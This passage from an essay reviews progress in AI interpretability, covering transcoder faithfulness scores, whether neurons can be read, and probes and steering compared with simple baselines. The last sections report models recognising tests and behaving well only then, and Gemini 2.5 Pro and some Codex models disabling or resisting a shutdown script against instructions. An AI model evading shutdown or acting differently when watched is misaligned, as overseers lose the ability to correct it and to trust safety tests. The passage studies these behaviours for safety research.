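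Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for this. The completeness score is the average share of each graph node's direct input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight given to the nodes that matter most for the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt entirely through features. A high replacement score is much harder to achieve. If a computation has three steps and 90% of the input at each step is explained, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

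Other groups have since built their own versions. Draye, Palit and colleagues released an open library and tested it on two small models (*CLT-Forge*, 2026). Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance worked on a model with 8 billion parameters (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026). Their method allows 360 active features per token across the whole model, and training determines how these are divided among the 36 layers.

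| Work | Model | Replacement score | Completeness score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | 0.61 (one example graph) | 0.80 (same graph) | 11.5% |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | 20–30% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 | 27% |

These rows are only loosely comparable because the models, prompts and number of features differ. The cleanest comparison is within the ByteDance work, which tested a version of Anthropic's original method and a new method on the same model and the same 100 prompts. The replacement score rose from 0.589 to 0.617, a small improvement, and the new method used 20% fewer active features. About 38% of the influence on the output still comes from error nodes, twenty months after Anthropic published its original method.

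Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the reconstruction error by only about 11%. If this trend continued, halving the error would take roughly 75 times as many features, and the cost of training had already kept the team from going larger. For ordinary sparse autoencoders, part of the error may remain however many features are added. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the curve that best fits their error as they grow includes a constant term.

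Much higher figures are possible on narrow tasks. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time on prompts about how an AI agent stores and uses memories. The models and transcoders differ from Anthropic's, but the choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap between 98.7% and 50%. A replacement could also get the top token right while missing most of the model's computation. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the full model's most likely tokens.

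People also read less of the graph than the scores cover. A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Their default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70. A graph with 27 nodes, which a person could read fairly quickly, scored 0.58.

### What the measures miss

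All these scores compare a model with a substitute, which may work differently inside. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens studying a substitute to biology, where researchers study one organism to learn about another. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a substitute with no error on its training data could have learned a different computation from the model's.

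*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this happening in a toy model whose computation was known in advance. The toy model reached its answer in several steps. The transcoder got the same answer by adding up several one-step circuits, because the penalty that keeps the number of active features low can favour such shortcuts. Anthropic's own graphs may contain an example. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer has a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduces them all to features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model builds up its answer over several layers, the graph misrepresents how it works.

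Interventions on the original model can expose such errors. For example, when researchers replace the Texas features in the Dallas circuit with California ones, the model answers "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this as a partly independent check, because a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that the original doesn't show. Across many such tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted an intervention's effects on the next few layers reasonably well, but its effects many layers later much less well.

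The scores also don't measure how well a graph explains attention, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. A graph could have a perfect replacement score and still leave out the most interesting step. When Anthropic's team traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the Aunt Sally example, the graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise left out how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

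Bushnaq raised a deeper objection in a comment under the 2023 dialogue, using the example of a network that draws animals from fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and perhaps "fat giraffe" if it were large enough. It could reconstruct the activations well, but the part of the network that does the drawing uses only the fifty variables, not features for particular animals. If those variables were set to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one even if its training data contained none, and someone with only the list of animals couldn't explain how.

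nostalgebraist replied that language models are different, because they do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. An autoencoder doesn't have room for a thousand separate animals when it also has to cover Latin grammar and computer code, so it has some reason to learn the variables for each task instead. Sam Marks, another researcher, reported an experiment that bears on part of the dispute. He and his collaborators trained autoencoders on a small language model with random weights, to see whether good-looking features would appear just because text has structure. The results looked bad, and the best features were active only on particular words. Autoencoders therefore seem to find something that the model has learned. Whether these are the variables that the model computes with is harder to show, and no reconstruction score settles it.

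The replacement score counts a feature as explained even if nobody knows what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", expecting to find a feature for saying "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. The researchers mislabeled features even in addition, where they could test every possible input. They mistook a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5 when they looked only at examples of text. They expected labels to be even less reliable in areas such as refusals, where nobody can check every case.

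Coverage can also be worst on the prompts where people most need it. Anthropic's team gave Claude a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. The researchers wanted to trace the refusal to the words that caused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They suspected that the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training text. A good average score on ordinary text therefore gives little assurance about prompts like this one, which attackers have good reason to write.

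## Whether individual neurons can already be read

Many of these problems arise because researchers study a substitute for the model. The model's own neurons have no reconstruction error, but researchers largely stopped trying to read them once too many of them seemed to respond to several unrelated things. If the neurons are readable, researchers can start work on a new model as soon as they have its weights, without training a substitute first.

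Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons can already be read. He helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, and now works at Goodfire. His essay, published on 15 October 2026, makes the strongest recent case that the field could start to move fast. He describes two approaches. In the first, researchers look directly at a network's neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them, and have large numbers of AI agents run experiments to test explanations. In the second, they guess that the network contains a long list of features and design increasingly sophisticated ways to extract them, usually ignoring the original neurons. The field began with the first approach and fell back on the second because networks looked tangled.

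Neurons supposedly mix features because of superposition. If a network mixes features only because they rarely occur together, many different mixtures would work about equally well, so a researcher could learn almost nothing from the one that training happens to produce. Cammarata thinks that he and his colleagues misread the examples that convinced the field of this. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and some of his evidence is much stronger than the rest.

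### The old examples again

The most famous example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to the two, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article about the essay. He was among the researchers who looked for a shared feature in 2020 and found none. A V shape doesn't obviously explain why cat legs also activated the neuron. The resemblance is also weak evidence on its own, because people can find some resemblance between almost any two pictures.

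Cammarata's objection to the other famous example is stronger. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and the researchers took this to be superposition. If the network were storing the car there, something in a later layer would have to recover it from that combination of neurons. Cammarata reports that nothing in the later layers does this, which anyone with the model's weights can check. He also never saw another circuit of this kind, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

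He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it detects one step at a time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it also came to respond to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

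This explanation could also be too easy, since a patient person can invent a chain between any two things. Watching the neuron during training helps test it. If the network were assigning uses to neurons arbitrarily, a neuron's new uses could be unrelated to its existing ones, whereas recursive generalization predicts that each new use will be close to an existing one. Cammarata says he has seen new uses appear close to existing ones everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find when he retrained the original InceptionV1. The "iy" neuron is still ambiguous when it is active, so both later layers and researchers need other information to tell whether it indicates a spelling or a hobby.

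Cammarata's best experiment tests a new version of InceptionV1, a network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He blames weak tools and a design that made the later layers overflow. Engineers have since found ways to help deep layers learn better. When he trained the network with such changes, using the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

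He then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons respond to unrelated things, neurons in a smaller network should respond to more of them. Instead, they responded to broader categories. One neuron might detect every kind of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. This is good evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, although it depends on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

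An earlier result points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The most important principal components scored better than the most important neurons on two measures of completeness, and participants in a user study found them easier to understand. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1. If old designs cause messy neurons, AlexNet's should be messy too, so the result tells us little about current models.

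### From 1.7% to 90%

Language models are the more important case because people now worry about them. In many of them, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Researchers call these two sides the neuron's poles, and each can have its own function.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand about 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

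Results from 2023 suggested that few individual neurons could be read. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much networks or tools have improved, because the models, the methods and the definition of an interpretable neuron have all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. One Qwen neuron activates on text about the Titanic, and more weakly on text about other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Whether it has one function or several depends on how many of the weaker activations are counted. His team's tool also miscounted some neurons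 because it used only the text before a token. Several of the Titanic neuron's activations that seemed unrelated were on words just before "boat". He would have preferred to leave the score out, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each. At two poles per neuron, that makes about 3.3 million poles. The unexplained 2–4% is therefore between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, which is more than enough to contain a dangerous mechanism.

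### Testing the descriptions

The technical evidence followed on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper's five authors, including Cammarata, are all at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts.

They first tested how many of the active neurons the model needs. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. Researchers can therefore ignore most weak activations, which leaves far fewer to explain. But the remaining neurons kept their exact activations, so the test doesn't measure whether anyone can understand them.

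An increase of 2.9% also matters more than it sounds. In the earlier illustration, where the model had a loss of 2.0 and each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.4, a 2.9% rise would make the model equivalent to one trained with about 72% of the compute. This is much better than the 10% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-4 autoencoder, but the comparison favors the neurons because an autoencoder has to rebuild the activations, while this test only keeps the largest ones.

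Tigges and colleagues next tested what each neuron does within the model. They traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped its firings into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, and the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Rare modes have little effect on average, but dangerous behaviour may be rare too, so an auditor couldn't safely ignore them.

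AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues gave the descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random text. This shows that the descriptions contain real information, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on mentions of the Titanic, the description "ships" would usually separate those mentions from a random recipe or tax form, but the test wouldn't show whether the neuron also fires on the Lusitania.

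A score of 95% is also less impressive because strong firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 with strong firings and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five out of six flags would be false. Such a description is a good guide to what a neuron responds to, but a poor substitute for running the model to see when the neuron fires strongly.

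Simulation is a harder test. The judge used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where it fires strongly, and the researchers replaced the real values in the model with the predicted ones. This undid 73% of the harm from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most a simulation could have undone. A vague description would do badly because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires, as well as the topic it fires on. However, the test leaves out weak activations and covers the loss of only one neuron at a time. To get a score for neurons that could be fairly compared with the others, researchers would have to simulate every neuron at once, and the errors could then accumulate from layer to layer, as they do with sparse autoencoders.

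The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing result, because the agents had to go beyond the examples anyone had seen. It shows that the description describes something that makes the neuron fire, though other things could make it fire too.

All of these results depend on which text the researchers used. A few days after the paper appeared, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work in a LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but asked to see it repeated on stranger material, including gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and prompts written to get around the model's safety training. People want interpretability partly because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, so success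 on familiar text is less interesting than success on unfamiliar text. The post's author suggested that an explanation should let someone predict the model's behaviour better than they could from reading the prompt alone. Anthropic's trouble with the scrambled malware request shows why this standard is reasonable.

### What a neuron adds to the model

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic provide some support from outside Goodfire. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. An MLP neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream every time it fires, multiplied by its activation, so the vector can be simple even when the inputs that make the neuron fire look unrelated.

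One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in one layer to those in another. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read how the model recalls it.

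This evidence weakens the argument that polysemantic inputs make neurons useless, but it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron has two uses, and a person who sees it fire can't tell from that alone whether the subject is hacking or scripture.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors. These detectors generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons did about as well as methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. They are attractive because they can be tried quickly, without extra training or labelled examples.

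### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity test covered one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token.

In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed went up about twentyfold. The other families show the same direction, though the size of the increase varies a lot:

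| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

An explanation in terms of neurons is accurate but far too long to read. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a person reading one label a second would need about 80 hours for a single token. The cross-layer transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained used only 360 active features per token across an 8-billion-parameter model. That makes for a short explanation, but it leaves a lot out, since the reconstruction error was 27%.

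AI agents can read much faster than people, and nobody needs to read every neuron to answer a particular question. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model, and inneratom-ai credits them with this result. The large neuron counts therefore rule out reading everything a model does, but it may still be possible to find the few hundred neurons behind one answer.

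inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves something out. The model has a "shared expert", a group of neurons that runs on every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If one ranks all the neurons together, 12% is enough to stay within the same loss. That is still sparse, but much less so than the headline suggests.

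The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. It sorts tokens before they reach the experts, so an expert neuron may seem to respond to only a few kinds of token partly because it never receives the others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't tried this on the model that Goodfire tested, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

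This study counts how many neurons a model needs. It doesn't examine what any of them means, so despite its title, it doesn't contradict the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

### The connections between neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, at least in models that are using most of their capacity. She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, and packing extra features into the neurons would presumably require more components than neurons.

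The need for compression is much greater in the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. These nearly 37,000 neurons all write to a stream with 768 dimensions, which has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions.

This makes it hard to read a circuit from the weights. A neuron in an early layer affects a neuron in a later one by writing a vector to the residual stream, and the strength of the connection depends on how well that vector lines up with the direction the later neuron reads. With so many vectors in so few dimensions, some will line up by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how two components that never interact on real text can still have a large weight between them. Someone reading the weights would mistake that connection for part of a circuit.

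Turner and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still regard neurons as polysemantic. But they expect the problem to remain even if researchers find a perfect set of features, so it would also remain if Cammarata turned out to be completely right about neurons. Researchers can get around it by tracing which connections matter while the model processes actual text, as Tigges and colleagues did. But the results then apply only to that text, and they don't bring researchers closer to reading the network like a computer program, in a way that holds for every input.

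Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect neurons to be enough. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Thinking in Silico*), he described the MLP layers as already fairly tractable but forecast that researchers would need different tools for the residual stream and for attention.

### Labelled parts and an understood whole

*Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of neuron poles for which his team can identify a main job, because Hilton's figure is about how much people understand of what the model does with those poles. No accepted measure would produce a figure as exact as 0.01%, so it is best read as an expert's judgement that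 the share is tiny.

A similar gap exists in a large company. Someone could have an accurate one-line job description for every employee and still not know why the company turned down a particular loan. The descriptions would help them work out whom to ask, but the answer would depend on who spoke to whom, what information they had and whose opinion counted.

Knowing what two parts of a model do separately may not tell us what they do together. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of steering vectors on common language models. Each vector steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt also trained a single vector that steered the model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it was applied. He trained the vectors to do this, and the effects of a model's own neurons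 may combine more predictably. But neurons also add vectors to the residual stream, so researchers can't assume that the effects of several neurons will simply add up.

Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to the same summary. Calling it little more than a hunch was fair when he said it in October, and close to Cammarata's own description of the essay. It is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests. The claim that the essay makes none of the problems easier seems too strong if those problems include where to start. Neel Nanda's view, that the work is interesting but doesn't greatly change the overall picture of the field, fits the evidence better. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations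 of neurons matter.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand models completely, by breaking them into interpretable components, to work that should help with safety within about 18 months. This isn't strong evidence against Cammarata, since the change began before his essay and many of the reasons for it are about urgency. For example, models have attacked real computer systems, and the company needs to find out why. But a leading team with full access to some of the best models evidently doesn't think it can wait for a complete explanation.

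### Goodfire's stake in the answer

Hilton also complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Goodfire sells interpretability and would find more customers if people believed that models were readable. That financial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but the most striking numbers so far come from the company's own staff.

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, had reportedly spoken with Goodfire several times. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches over the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of Goodfire's backers. The Information's newsletter on the talks, *The Controversial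 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

On 16 November OpenAI also named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, but Goodfire's position is still awkward because it will be judging the safety of a company that considered buying it. Altman's interest shows that interpretability has become commercially valuable, but it is no evidence that Cammarata is right about neurons. inneratom-ai may provide a better test, as it plans to label neurons itself and check the 90% figure.

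## Whether interpretability beats simpler methods

Under a second notion of traction, an interpretability method counts as progress if it does a job better than a baseline, the simpler method that people would otherwise use. A company that wants to catch harmful requests, for example, can try several tools and keep the best one without settling whether neurons or features are the right unit. Beating a baseline bears more directly on the pace of AI than coverage does, because a tool that accounts for 90% of a layer saves no time if a one-line instruction does the job better.

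### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to recognise users who intend harm. They had reason to expect that SAEs would help. An ordinary probe can use every number in a layer's activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples and fail when those patterns change. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each standing for an idea such as violence or danger, should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

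The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training, to harmful prompts and by putting harmful text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises not used in training.

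The score was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompt types and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did very well on familiar prompt types but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

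Another check suggests the problem was that the SAE had lost information needed for the task. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The drop on unfamiliar prompts, from 0.999 to about 0.95, means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, up from 0.1%. Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" may depend too much on people's judgement for a few concepts to capture it, but then it would be odd that the ordinary probe did so well.

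SAEs did once help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team fixed the data, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the final comparison is a little unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, were able to find such flaws using simpler methods as well.

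Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to win, looked for conditions that should favor them, such as few training examples, rare positives or wrong labels. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. They also found that newer SAEs, which score better on reconstruction, weren't reliably better at practical tasks.

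Ordinary probes also read the model's activations, so these results count against SAEs but not against looking inside models. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked and suggested that companies could use them as monitors that need little compute. Their team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research.

### Steering against a plain prompt

A month or two earlier, a Stanford group had published a similar result for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks, using two sizes of Gemma 2. The detection task was to tell whether a passage expressed a given concept. The steering task was to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. The concepts, 500 for each layer tested, came from a public list of descriptions of SAE features.

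For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. The version of Claude that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge would have scored well on the concept but often badly on the instruction.

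| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts the request in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Retrains the model through a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both jobs from examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
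| SAE | Uses the feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with labelled examples | Uses the feature that best fits the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Ordinary probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model and counts words | 0.914 | not tested |

Wu and colleagues found that SAE features were worse at detecting concepts than a method that counts words. They had chosen the features by their automatic descriptions, which they say tend to be shallow. Most of the gap disappeared when they chose features using labelled examples instead, so the descriptions were largely responsible for it. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. An ordinary probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a direction that detects a concept in the activations won't necessarily control it.

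Another advantage of prompting is that it worked better on the larger model. Its average steering score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.16. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models usually follow instructions better. Developers therefore improve the prompting baseline as a side effect of building larger models, and interpretability researchers have a higher score to match each time.

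*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly reversed the result. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature got a tag as its label if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. Features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, at least for topics from several of the forums, but prompting still did better.

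Jørgensen and Hansen made the test easier by keeping only the best matches between features and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the list whether or not the matching feature steered well. The selected features steered better than random ones even with the old labels, so some of the improvement came from picking features that steer well. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's topics than in the original benchmark, perhaps because the topics were simpler. The result shows that some SAE features have the effects their labels suggest, but it is less useful to someone who needs a feature for a particular concept.

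Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem like an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts. This objection doesn't matter to a customer who only wants answers about baseball. It is stronger when a prompt would defeat the purpose, for example when a researcher wants to know how a model behaves if it believes nobody is testing it.

### An older complaint

Before these tests, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) had already rejected nearly every argument that interpretability would reduce the risks from AI, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He objected that interpretability mostly explained behaviour after the fact and had done little to predict it. He doubted that it was a good way to catch deceptive models. He also thought that researchers with a particular goal should work on that goal directly, instead of hoping that interpretability would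 serve many goals at once.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that big breakthroughs make things possible that nobody could have imagined beforehand, and asked readers to imagine listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much. He had a point, since it could be used to defend almost any research programme, including those that come to nothing.

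Segerie later wrote that some of his claims were no longer correct and that he saw more promise in the field, mainly because of SAEs and some newer steering techniques. He still stood by his views on priorities. The SAE results of 2025 seem to support his original doubts more than his partial retraction.

### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team published on 1 December 2025, explains why they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with the progress that they and others had made. Models had also become more interesting to study, because they now showed behaviour that researchers had previously only speculated about, such as cheating on tasks and recognising when they were being tested. Most existing techniques struggled with this behaviour, since it involves large models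 that reason at length and act over many steps.

The team regrets how it spent 2024. It had measured SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error made possible or how small it had to be. The team feels that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it learned little about whether SAEs would work out, and that it learned far more from trying to use them.

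The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for goals that researchers can't yet reach. The team starts with a way in which research could help advanced AI go well, such as making it possible to test future models for dangerous behaviour. It then chooses a smaller goal that would help achieve this, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. The proxy task could be to find a current model whose behaviour changes when it recognises a test, and suppress the change. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

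They also want researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, ordinary probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and to build something new only when those fail. They think researchers who are just following their curiosity should stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that confirms what they learned.

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had learned to recognise them and behave well. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them. Subtracting the vector might also have made the model behave worse in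 general. Google DeepMind doubts this but thinks researchers have to check.

In another case, the team did not examine the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when they had told it to allow the shutdown. They read its reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence saying that shutdown did. It then complied every time. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the extra sentence.

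Two student projects the team supervised show how understanding a model can be useful in practice. One compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was built from. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The ordinary model could continue reasonably well after "Wait" but was bad at choosing when to write it. So the students had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

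In the other project, students studying false answers with SAEs came across features that were active on names the model had learned facts about. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer or reply that it didn't know. The team still values SAEs for this sort of discovery. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead of using SAEs.

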